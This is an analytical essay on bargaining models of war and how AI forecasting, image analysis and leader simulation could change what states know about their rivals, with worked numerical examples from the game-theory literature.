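Some military advantages, like the battle plans Lake and Wan mention, depend on surprise, so a state loses them by revealing them. Lindsey shows that this motive for secrecy can be enough to cause a war. Suppose B has a plan of attack that gives it a 0.6 chance of victory if A does not expect it, but only 0.4 if A prepares for it. War costs each side 0.05. If B reveals the plan, A prepares and they settle. Lindsey assumes they share the savings from peace equally, so B gets 0.4. If B keeps the plan secret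 and catches A unprepared, it expects 0.55 from fighting. B therefore prefers to hide the plan and fight, even though it could prove its strength at no direct cost. The Confederates at Munfordville had no such reason for secrecy, because their advantage in numbers did not depend on surprise.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had good information about American forces and resolve but did not know the American plan. American troop numbers were in the newspapers. Iraqi commanders thought the United States would negotiate after several thousand casualties. This was close to American thinking, since the guidance to the US commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, treated 10,000 casualties as unacceptable. American planners expected about that many from a direct assault on Kuwait, but only 3,000 to 5,000 from an attack through the desert to the west, which Iraq did not anticipate. The United States could easily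 have shown Iraq that the desert route was passable, but this would have destroyed the advantage of using it.

Overestimating a rival can also lead to war in Lindsey's model. In 1756 British intelligence reported large French preparations to invade England, but there were no troop transports in the Channel ports. Britain kept an unnecessarily strong fleet at home and left the Mediterranean island of Minorca poorly defended. France seized it, and Britain declared war. In the simpler models, overestimating B's strength keeps the peace because it leads A to offer more, but here it led Britain to defend the wrong place.

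States often keep plans of this kind secret. Lindsey cites a survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968, nearly three quarters of which involved surprise about the place or direction of the attack.

If A discovers B's plan and prepares for it, A both learns and changes p. In the example above, B's real payoff from war falls from 0.55 to 0.35, but B still expects 0.55 and will refuse anything less. To get a better settlement, A has to let B know that the surprise has failed, and B may then look for another plan.

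### Contests over resolve between nuclear-armed states

If a war would destroy both sides, it matters little which would win. It also makes little sense for either state to threaten to start the war deliberately, since carrying out the threat would be suicidal. This would change if A could find and destroy B's hidden nuclear forces before B used them. Otherwise, a crisis between nuclear-armed states is mainly a contest of resolve.

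Schelling used the idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance" to explain how such a contest can work. A state threatens to prolong a confrontation in which an accident, a false alarm or a local commander might start a nuclear war, rather than threatening to start one itself. In this strategy, called brinkmanship, both sides face a risk that grows as the crisis continues, until one of them backs down.

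Suppose a state gets 0 from a nuclear war, 1 from backing down and 1 + v from prevailing, where v is the extra value of getting its way. If it is sure that its rival will eventually yield, it will accept a total risk of nuclear war of up to v/(1 + v). This limit is 50 percent for a state with v = 1 and 20 percent for a state with v = 0.25.

Now suppose A has v = 1, so that prevailing is worth 2 to it. B will back down when the accumulated risk of disaster reaches either 20 percent or 70 percent. If A considers these breaking points equally likely, it does best to hold out until the risk reaches 20 percent and then back down if B has not. A's average payoff is then 1.2, with a 20 percent chance of disaster. If A knows B's breaking point, it holds out against a B that will yield at 20 percent and gives in at once to a B that will yield only at 70 percent. A's average payoff rises to 1.3, and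 the average risk of disaster falls to 10 percent.

Knowing B's breaking point prevents some crises that A would have lost, but it can also raise the risk of disaster by encouraging A to enter crises it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose there is only a 20 percent chance that B has the lower breaking point. An uninformed A would get 0.96 on average by holding out until the risk of disaster reaches 20 percent, so it prefers to back down at once. An informed A holds out whenever it knows that B will yield at 20 percent, which raises the average risk of disaster from zero to 4 percent.

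These figures apply when B does not react to what A knows. If B realised that A knew B's breaking point and would hold out beyond it, B would do better to give in immediately, and neither side would run any risk. B might instead try to raise its breaking point, for example by making a public promise that would be damaging to break. If A keeps its knowledge secret, B has no new reason to give in early, so A has to run the full 20 percent risk to win.

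A state may also be unsure how much it would gain by prevailing. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies what happens when states learn more about their own stakes. In the model, each of two states estimates what prevailing would be worth to it and decides how far to escalate before conceding, without knowing when disaster will strike. Neither can make an offer, so each can only continue or concede.

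If the two states start out alike and both assess their own stakes more accurately, disaster becomes less likely. A state that learns it has little to gain concedes earlier, while one that learns it has much to gain holds out longer. The crisis ends as soon as one state concedes, and Sorokin and Winter prove that the earlier concessions outweigh the extra persistence.

States can be much more likely to end a crisis before disaster when each knows how much it values prevailing. If that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 for each state, the chance of ending the crisis in time is 29 percent when each state knows only the average and 53 percent when each knows its own exact value. If the range is only 0 to 1, the same knowledge raises the chance from 80 to 87 percent, so lower stakes also help. Delaying disaster does not help, because both states respond by escalating further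 before they concede.

If two states are identical and only one learns slightly more about its own stakes, the risk of disaster still falls, but by half as much as if both had learned the same amount. If the states start out unequal, even a small one-sided improvement can raise the risk. In one example, one state knows exactly what prevailing is worth to it and the other knows little more than the average value. The poorly informed state concedes almost immediately, so the crisis nearly always ends peacefully. If that state learns a little more about its stakes, it sometimes holds out longer, and the risk rises.

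That example depends on how Sorokin and Winter choose among several equilibria. They assume a tiny chance that either state will never concede, and let that chance shrink to zero. They also assume that each state's gain from prevailing is independent of the other's, which may not be true if both want the same oil field.

This result concerns each state's knowledge of its own stakes, not its opponent's, so it does not show whether a crisis would be safer if A could read B's resolve. A could try to improve B's knowledge of its own stakes by telling B's leaders how little they stood to gain, but they would have good reason to suspect a bargaining tactic.

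## How much AI can now reveal about a rival state

The examples so far assumed that A knew whatever the calculation required about B. Real AI systems forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters, but they often miss the start of wars in places that have been at peace. No public test shows that they can predict what a particular leader will decide in secret.

### Sorting images, intercepts and public records

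Satellites and listening posts collect far more than analysts can examine, so intelligence services use AI to pick out what deserves a closer look. Maven, a US military system, finds objects such as vehicles in images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly about 84 percent of the time. Maven was correct about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow, but it worked much faster. Newer systems are probably more accurate.

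Civilian researchers have applied the same approach at sea. In 2024 the non-profit Global Fishing Watch and its academic partners published a study in which they used machine learning to find ships in five years of satellite images and compared the results with the tracking signals that ships broadcast. About three quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in the public tracking data. A navy would find it similarly hard to hide a ship by switching off its transmitter, but a rival could not learn the ship's orders from its position.

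Intelligence agencies do not publish comparable scores for intercepted calls and messages, and the evidence for public records is mostly anecdotal. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes an AI agent that read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files and monitored Vatican newsletters for the pope's travel plans. The author estimates that an AI system can do a week of his kind of research in half an hour, though such systems still fail to open some web pages that people can read.

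This work mostly improves A's estimate of B's forces, and therefore of p, if B has not disguised them. It helps A less in estimating B's resolve.

### Forecasting political events

An AI forecaster is usually a commercial language model inside a program that takes it through the research step by step. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking one made by the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it put the chance at 7 percent.

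Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), GPT-4 did not do significantly better in 2023 than a constant 50 percent forecast on questions from a live tournament.

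ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. Its questions come either from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of violent events, or from prediction markets and forecasting platforms ("market questions"). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

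*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already claimed parity with superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111. However, the test used questions whose outcomes were already known, so the system's searches might have turned up the answers.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity between AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench. The company has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, although they usually discuss and revise them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also warns that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time.

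Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices in its instructions. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, looked at all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they received, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Neither did the superforecasters' median. There is no market price for B's reservation point, so a system that does well by copying prices couldn't estimate it that way.

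On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a forecasting platform, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of human and AI entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The most points went to entrants whose forecasts stayed closest to the right answer for longest. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions cover only about the next four months.

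Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by 20 points per question. By spring 2026, the gap was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, which is not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

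A state whose AI matches the best human forecasters is no more accurate than a rival that employs them, but it can make forecasts faster and in greater numbers. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A could therefore ask such a system thousands of questions about B and repeat them every day.

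### Forecasting armed conflict

VIEWS, a research project that forecasts political violence, has held two contests for statistical models of war. Entrants in the first had to predict changes in the number of deaths. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that, on common measures, most of those models did worse than a rule that always predicts no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of fighting in previously peaceful places.

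A high accuracy rate can be misleading because peace is so common. In the project's data, countries had no deaths in 87 percent of monthly observations, so a forecaster who always predicted zero would be right that often but would never warn of a war. Forecasting only the average can also hide the risk of a large death toll, since a 1 percent chance of 100 deaths has the same average as a certainty of one death. The second contest therefore required entrants to give probabilities for the whole range of possible death tolls.

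Thirteen teams entered a competition to forecast deaths in state-based conflicts for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They had data up to April 2024, so nobody could have known the answers. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one of the entries, lists three scoring measures. The first rewards forecasts that put most of their probability near the true number, the second penalises forecasts that gave the true number little chance, and the third rewards narrow ranges that contain the true number.

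In trials on earlier years, one team's transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) had better average scores than the simple benchmarks on two of these measures. It did worse than a benchmark that reuses a country's past death tolls on the measure that penalises forecasts for giving a low probability to what actually happened. Complex models can therefore improve on simple ones without being much better at forecasting unexpected outcomes.

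Most of these conflicts are civil wars, and the contests measure how many people die, not who wins or what terms the two sides would accept. Forecasts that score well would help an aid agency decide where to send supplies, but they would be of little use for estimating p in a war between A and B, which may never have fought each other.

### Simulating a leader

The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had developed a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The chatbot draws on secret intelligence as well as public information. The report gave no figures on how often the virtual leaders' answers match what the real leaders do. A fair test would compare the chatbot's predictions, made before the real decisions, with those of experienced analysts and with a simple guess that the leader will carry on as before.

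A chatbot may imitate a leader's speech well and still estimate his resolve wrongly. According to Fearon's cheap-talk argument, a leader with little resolve can give the same speeches as a resolute one, so a system trained only on speeches cannot distinguish between them. Private instructions to negotiators would be more useful, but A needs a spy or an intercept to get them.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues used a war game to compare language models with people more directly. They had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same roles. The models broadly agreed with the experts on the overall course but differed significantly on individual actions, and could be more aggressive. Telling the models to imitate extreme characters, such as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, made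 no significant difference to the results.

This is a serious weakness in a tool for simulating particular leaders, because A wants to know how they differ. The models in that study were older than those that now do well in forecasting tournaments, and newer ones may capture these differences better. The experts were not heads of government, and nobody in the game risked losing a war, so a model that matched them perfectly might still be wrong about a real president.

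### From many questions to one decision

Forecasting tournaments average results over many questions, most of which have public answers within months, but A has to make one offer to one rival, with few precedents and with the most important facts hidden. Good calibration, which means that a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, does not solve this problem. If 70 percent of states like B are resolute, a forecaster who always answers "70 percent" is perfectly calibrated but tells A nothing about how B differs from the others.

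In the earlier example with two possible kinds of rival, an imperfect source led A to replace a generous offer with a stingy one. Even an excellent forecaster could have this effect. Suppose the chance that B is resolute is again 0.7, and A has a forecaster that identifies each kind of B correctly 86 percent of the time. If the forecaster expressed its findings as calibrated probabilities, its Brier score would be about 0.11, close to the superforecasters' 0.111 on the past ForecastBench questions.

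A would still make the stingy offer whenever this forecaster judged B irresolute, and the risk of war would rise from zero to about 10 percent. Brier scores from different question sets are not strictly comparable, and B's resolve is probably harder to judge than most questions on ForecastBench.

Forecasting rare decisions produces many false alarms. Suppose B's government decides on war in one month out of a hundred, and A's system raises an alarm in 90 percent of those months and in 5 percent of the others. Only about 15 percent of its alarms would then be correct, which is a weak basis for mobilising an army.

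A also needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely B is to fight if A offers it 0.2. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay from November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but expected them to improve gradually.

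Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what an offer would cause. Harsh demands, such as ultimatums, may often succeed only because states choose their targets carefully. An AI system could try to account for this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances separately. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine.

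Researchers at the institute are studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody can replay a real crisis this way, so A would have to trust that skill shown in the game carries over to real crises.

Forecasts about the same subject can also share an error. Year after year, human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI, even though they do well on most other subjects. If A's analysts misunderstand B's ruling party, every forecast about B could be wrong in the same direction, and asking the system more questions would not correct the error. B may also change its plans because it knows A is forecasting them.

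None of these tests gave an AI system a state's secret files. An intelligence service with good access to B could do better than the public scores suggest, but the improvement would come from the access, not the forecasting method.

### Data, judgement and the length of a lead

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. They argue that this makes data and judgement more valuable, just as cheaper cars would raise the demand for fuel. Prediction needs data, and acting on a prediction needs judgement, by which they mean deciding which outcomes matter and how much. They expect AI to work best where data are plentiful and people agree on the goal, as in some logistics, and worst in strategy and command.

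Even with a better forecast of B, A's leaders would still have to judge how much their own soldiers' lives are worth to them, and the right offer depends on that judgement. When an AI system estimates a 50 percent chance that B is resolute, they should make the stingy offer if they put their losses from a war at 0.1, but the generous one if they put them at 0.25.

Forecasting systems spread quickly. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner of the September Metaculus Cup, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

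B can also catch up by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed closed models by roughly four months on general benchmarks. First Proof (2026) found a wider gap in research mathematics. In its October test, the best closed system solved nine out of ten problems and the open-weight system solved none. Reviewers judged the open-weight system generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, which implies a lag of at least ten months. The test covered only one open-weight system and ten mathematics problems, so it is weak evidence about forecasting, but it shows that general benchmarks can understate the lag on hard tasks.

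A lead of four to ten months is long compared with a crisis. The 1914 crisis went from an assassination to a general war in under six weeks. State A could forecast better than state B throughout such a crisis, but it could not count on keeping its lead for the length of a ten-year treaty.

Sensors and secret data spread more slowly than AI models. An open-weight model lets B analyse its own files without sending them to a foreign company, but it does not give B satellites, intercepts or an informant in A's cabinet. Those take years to acquire. B can buy some satellite images, though the seller's government may be able to cut off the supply. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through a US government programme.

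Data can also give one forecaster an edge over another. Mantic, a British startup, supplies its system with paywalled datasets that general models cannot easily reach. Liang's victory suggests that such data may not decide a forecasting contest on public questions. They are likely to matter more when the answer depends on a document that only one side has.

### Great powers and small ones

The forum essay on AI prediction services and war, written before GPT-4, predicted fewer wars between great and small powers but little change in the risk of war between great powers. The first prediction rests on the assumption that great powers would gain a large advantage in military prediction and small ones would not. States might respond to better prediction as they did to satellites, by turning to new forms of secrecy and espionage.

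The essay also predicted that AI forecasting would favour defenders for the next 5 to 15 years. Early warning makes surprise attacks harder, while an attacker needs a lot of data about its target, which can respond by acting unpredictably. Small powers might be the exception, because they may be less able to act unpredictably.

Forecasting has become much cheaper and easier to obtain. A small state can now buy or build a system that forecasts public events about as well as the best human forecasters. It could use that system to estimate whether a great power's allies would support a war, or how long the great power's voters would tolerate it. The great power still has more satellites, more intercepted communications and more analysts who can interpret them, so its advantage now comes more from its data than from its forecasting method.

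The effect of that advantage on the risk of war depends partly on what the great power would have offered without it. Better knowledge can prevent a war if the great power would otherwise have gambled on a low offer. But a great power that would otherwise have made a generous offer may gamble on a low one if it has a forecast that is right 86 percent of the time.

The essay also warns that each government might rely on its own forecasting services and distrust everyone else's, especially if the systems were opaque. Language models can at least write out their reasons, which might help two governments find where their forecasts differ. But a government would still have to withhold any reason based on secret intelligence.

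Governments have begun to use these services. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Mantic has worked for the British government and that Veniamin Veselovsky, a founder of Preseen, worries that Russia or China may have better systems. Tournament results cannot show whether they do, because a state has no reason to enter its best system in a public contest.

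## When only one side forecasts the war accurately

Blainey thought that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength. If so, they should end when fighting has brought the two estimates together. The states can disagree even when only one expects to win. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.45, the estimates add up to 1.15, so at least one is too high.

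If A forecasts the war correctly, only B can be wrong. Political scientists disagree about whether optimism can lead rational states to war, and the danger of B's error depends partly on the answer.

### The dispute over mutual optimism

Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that Blainey's explanation fails for rational states. They start with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each player pays a small fee. A 4 is good enough to play against a random roll. But Bob would refuse with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, he has at least a 4, and Alice's 4 can only tie or lose. She should refuse with a 4, and so should he. The same reasoning rules out a 5. Two players with sixes would tie and lose their fees, so nobody ever plays.

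Their theorem applies this reasoning to war. It assumes that the states have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs given the same information, and that war occurs only if both stand firm, since either can choose a settlement instead. Whenever war occurs, each state must therefore expect at least as much from fighting as from settling. Averaged over all the situations in which they fight, the states' chances of victory add up to 1, and so do their shares under the settlement. Because war also has costs, they cannot both expect at least as much from fighting.

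The result still holds under some kinds of irrationality, such as a habit of ignoring bad news, but it fails if a state has ruled out the truth. Fey and Ramsay give the example of a country that will certainly lose but is convinced it will win. If its opponent knows the truth, both may be willing to fight.

Suppose Alice could see both dice. She would play only when she was sure to win, so Bob should refuse every game she accepted. By this logic, if B knew that A's forecasts were excellent, A's readiness to fight would be enough to make B back down.

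Slantchev and Tarar reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that a crisis does not work like a bet. Alice wants to hide a good roll so that Bob will play, and she has no reason to play with a bad one. A strong state wants its rival to know that it is strong, because it would rather get good terms than fight. A weak state wants the same terms, so it also acts as though it were ready to fight. The rival therefore learns much less from a state's apparent readiness to fight than Bob learns from Alice's willingness to play.

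Slantchev and Tarar also object that either state in Fey and Ramsay's game can impose peace on the other. Suppose two equally strong states would each get 0.25 from a war, and the available settlement gives one of them 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second state would rather fight, and both know it, but the game still ends in peace because the first can insist on the settlement. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that this assumption produces the peace, whatever the states believe.

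In Slantchev and Tarar's account, optimism leads to war through the risk-return trade-off, when A risks a low offer and a strong B rejects it. Fey and Ramsay had objected that A learns from the refusal that B is strong and would then want to settle. Slantchev and Tarar show that this need not happen if B could have more than two levels of strength. Suppose B's chance of victory could be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and war costs each side 0.1. If A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is the strongest type and a 33 percent chance that it is the middle type, A opens with an offer of 0.15. A refusal rules out only the weakest type. If A could make one more offer, it would choose 0.4, which the strongest type would also refuse.

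Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, argue that a war in which only one side has private information is not a case of mutual optimism. They compare war to the light in an office that two students share. The light may be on when both are in, but one student is enough to switch it on. In bargaining, they call two states mutually optimistic when their expected payoffs from war add up to more than the stake, so no division satisfies both. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, try several definitions and find none under which mutual optimism is both necessary and sufficient for war.

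Much of this dispute is about what counts as optimism. Both pairs of researchers accept that private information can lead to war, and the 2011 reply drops the assumption that either side can impose peace.

### When A can see B's army

We can use an example from *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) to work out what happens when one side gains an intelligence advantage. Each state is equally likely to have a new weapon, a defence against that weapon, or neither. Peace gives each state half of the stake, and either can start a war. Suppose war costs each side 0.05. The table gives state A's chance of winning.

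| | B has the weapon | B has the defence | B has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has the weapon | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A has the defence | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A has neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If each state knows only what it has itself, a state attacks if and only if it has the weapon, so war occurs in five of the nine combinations. A state with the defence has an average chance of victory of about 0.57, which makes war seem worth more than half the stake. It still does not attack, because its choice matters only if the other state is not attacking. The other state then does not have the weapon, and the chance of beating it is only 0.5.

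Now suppose A can see what B has, and B knows this. If A has the weapon and B has the defence, A no longer attacks, because it would win only 30 percent of the time. So when A holds back, B can no longer infer that A lacks the weapon. If B has the defence, it again puts its chance of victory at 57 percent, and now it attacks. War occurs in seven of the nine combinations instead of five.

One of the two new wars is between states that both have the defence. Both were optimistic before but stayed at peace. Fey and Ramsay claim more generally that if both sides are optimistic, giving one of them full information must lead to war. In their model, however, the peace terms are fixed, so A cannot offer B more than half to prevent an attack.

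### The cost of B's error

If A can choose its offer, it can sometimes avoid war by conceding more to an overoptimistic B. But suppose A correctly estimates its chance of victory at p = 0.7, B thinks A's chance is only 0.4, and war costs each side 0.1. B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war and will accept nothing less, while A will concede at most 0.4. They fight, although the true bargaining range for B's share is 0.2 to 0.4.

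Let e be the amount by which B underestimates A's chance of winning. The least that B will accept is then (1 − p) + e − b, and the most that A will concede is (1 − p) + a. A deal is possible only if

e ≤ a + b.

No deal exists if B's error is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war. This condition does not depend on p, so a very strong A is no safer from war than a weak one. Smaller losses make the problem worse. If new weapons cut each side's losses from 0.1 to 0.05, the error needed to rule out a settlement falls from just over 0.2 to just over 0.1.

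| A's chance of winning, according to B | Least B will accept | Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (correct) | 0.2 | Settlement | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Settlement | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Settlement, barely | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | War | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The war payoffs in the last row are the true averages, not what B expects. Up to the limit, B gains from being wrong, and A loses what B gains. A government that sincerely overrates its army can get better terms than one that judges its army correctly, as long as the overestimate is not too large.

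When A forecasts accurately, its own errors no longer add to the disagreement. Suppose that before its forecasts improved, A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put A's chance at 0.55. The gap of 0.25 ruled out a deal. When A corrects its estimate to 0.7, the gap falls to 0.15 and they can settle.

But A may have been too pessimistic, in which case its error could have offset B's overconfidence. Suppose A put its chance of winning at 0.55 and B put A's chance at 0.4. A would have conceded a share of up to 0.55, which is enough to satisfy B. Once A learns that its chance is really 0.7, it will concede no more than 0.4, and they fight.

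B's mistake may be reasonable, because A may have concealed the information B needed to avoid it, such as the existence of an ally. In a study of secret alliances, Bas and Schub (2016) found that bargaining fails when a state's hidden capabilities are greater than its opponent expects.

### Whether A can correct B

If A tells B what it forecasts, B has little reason to believe the forecast without proof, because a weak A would make the same claim to get better terms.

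A also has no reason to correct B when B overestimates A's chance of winning. If B thought that chance was 0.85, it would accept 0.05, and A would gain 0.15 by saying nothing. B can work this out, so it should expect A to share only the forecasts that make A look strong.

Proof may reveal how A got its information. If A's forecast depends on reading B's military radio traffic and A shows B the transcripts, B will change its codes. Let k be the amount by which disclosure lowers A's chance of winning. If the proof convinces B, A can settle and keep p − k + b. If A says nothing and B's error, e, is too large for a deal, A fights and gets p − a. Disclosure is therefore better than war if k is less than a + b. If e is small enough for a deal, A can settle without disclosure by conceding e to B, so disclosure is worthwhile only if k is less than e.

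In the example, A should show the transcripts if this lowers its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.6, because it can then keep 0.7 of the stake, compared with an expected 0.6 from fighting. If its chance would fall to 0.45, it would keep only 0.55, so it should keep the secret and fight. These figures assume that A keeps all the savings from peace. If the states share them equally, as in Lindsey's model of secret plans, A should disclose only if k is below 0.1. Governments sometimes accept such losses, as the United States did when it published intelligence about Russian preparations in 2021–22.

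B may also suspect that A's forecast is forged. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that p is 0.7 and an 80 percent chance that it is 0.4. Its average estimate is 0.46, so it demands 0.44, which is too much for A. A then supplies a forecast of 0.7 with supporting documents. If B thinks a weak A, whose p is 0.4, would always produce such documents, it learns nothing from them. If B thinks a weak A would succeed in producing them only half the time, it raises the chance it assigns to p being 0.7 to one third. Its average estimate becomes 0.5 and its demand falls to 0.4, which is just low enough for a settlement.

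Leventoglu finds that the risk of war depends on which side has the private information. Suppose p, A's chance of winning, is 0.7 with a probability of 60 percent and 0.5 otherwise. Both states know these odds, and war costs each of them 0.1. If only B knows the true figure, A's best choice is to offer B 0.2, which B refuses whenever p is 0.5, so the risk of war is 40 percent.

If only A knows the true figure, a strong A would like to offer 0.2. B cannot always accept that offer, because a weak A would then make it too. But if B refuses it half the time, a weak A gains nothing by offering 0.2 instead of 0.4. In this equilibrium, B rejects a strong A's truthful claim half the time, and the risk of war is 30 percent. In another equilibrium, A offers 0.28 whether it is weak or strong, and there is no war. This equilibrium is less plausible because B would have to treat any lower offer as a sign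 of weakness, even though a strong A has less to lose from a refusal than a weak A does.

### Demonstrations of force

A might try to prove its claim with a military parade or a missile test. *Signaling in the Shadow of Conflict* (Wolton, 2018) finds that such costly displays may reveal nothing before a war. In its model, one state can signal its private cost of war, and the other then makes a final offer.

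Suppose A has a 0.7 chance of winning, and its cost of war is either 0.02 (resolute) or 0.2 (irresolute). A resolute A would get 0.68 from a war, and an irresolute A would get 0.5. If B could tell them apart, it would offer each exactly that much. A resolute A gains nothing from holding a military parade to show its resolve, because if B mistakes it for an irresolute one and offers 0.5, it can fight and still get 0.68. Only an irresolute A has a reason to stage the parade, because it would gain 0.18 if B took it for a resolute one. Since a resolute A won't spend anything to distinguish itself, Wolton concludes that no display can separate the two.

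This result, which conflicts with the usual view that costly signals are more credible than words, depends on B keeping all the savings from peace. If a resolute A could expect to get some of them, it could gain from a parade. Also, A's secret in Wolton's model is its cost of war, whereas here B misjudges A's strength. Passing a test that a weak army would fail is direct evidence of strength, as the Confederate guns at Munfordville were. Such a test would be less useful if A's advantage lay in forecasting what B's commanders will do, because A could demonstrate that skill only by giving B a chance to change its plans.

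### Shared and neutral forecasts

B might trust a forecast more if it came from a neutral party instead of A. Suppose B begins with its estimate of 0.4, receives a neutral forecast of 0.7, and takes a weighted average of the two. Giving the neutral forecast a weight of one third is enough to raise B's estimate to 0.5, the point at which a deal becomes possible.

A and B could also run a forecasting system together, using data that both have checked. This would remove the suspicion of forgery, but the data would exclude anything that either state was unwilling to show the other. If B is wrong because A has a secret ally, a forecast based on data that omits the ally will repeat B's mistake and may appear to confirm B's view.

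A could instead give its secrets to a neutral forecaster in confidence. The forecaster could not then explain its forecast to B, and A would still want to share only the secrets that helped its case. Wolton notes that in some models of mediation, even the best mediator has to leave some risk of war, because otherwise the two sides would not tell it the truth. A forecaster with its own sources would depend less on what the states chose to tell it. B would also have some reason to take its forecasts seriously because of its public record, though few of its past forecasts would concern a war like this one.

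### Learning through fighting

A battle is harder to fake than a forecast. Suppose again that B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that p is 0.7 and an 80 percent chance that it is 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, let p also be A's chance of winning each battle, and let the rest of the war always reduce each side's payoff by another 0.1.

If A wins the first battle, B raises its estimate of the chance that p is 0.7 to about 30 percent. It now demands 0.41, still slightly more than A will give. After a second A victory, B's estimate rises to 43 percent and its demand falls to 0.37, so the two states can settle. This is Blainey's account of how wars end, and both sides have fought two battles to reach an agreement that was available before the first. A also needs some luck, because with a true 0.7 chance of winning each battle, it wins the first two only 49 percent of the time.

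In the cases so far, B would have agreed with A if it had seen and trusted the same evidence. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped the common prior in a 2004 model, so their states can disagree for reasons other than private information, which can lead to war. Fey and Ramsay show that any game of this kind is strategically equivalent to one in which states have a common prior but process information imperfectly. They prefer the second version because it explains why the states disagree.

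Whether sharing information would help A depends on why the two sides disagree. A can supply a fact that B lacks. But if B's generals have a different theory of how modern wars are won, B might still demand 0.5 even if A handed over all its files. Two governments that relied on different AI models could reach the same impasse with identical data.

Battles can still change B's mind, because both sides can usually agree on who won. But this may take a long time. If B initially saw only a 1 percent chance that p was 0.7, A would have to win seven battles in a row before B lowered its demand to a level A could accept. If B had ruled out that value entirely, no number of victories would persuade it.

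## When the weaker state does not know how much the stronger one knows

B may be unsure what A knows as well as how strong A is. For example, B may not know whether A has read the instructions B gave its negotiators. Game theorists call this higher-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the other side knows or believes rather than about the facts. B acts on what it thinks A knows, so B's belief affects the talks even when the belief is wrong.

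### Bluffing against a state that already knows

In the earlier example with two possible rivals, a resolute B accepts no less than 0.25 and an irresolute B accepts 0.05. Suppose B is irresolute and A offers it 0.05. B can accept, or refuse and wait for a second, final offer. Waiting lowers each side's payoff by 0.05, perhaps through lost trade or the expense of keeping troops mobilised. An uninformed A takes the refusal as a sign of resolve and raises its offer to 0.25. An informed A repeats 0.05, and B accepts.

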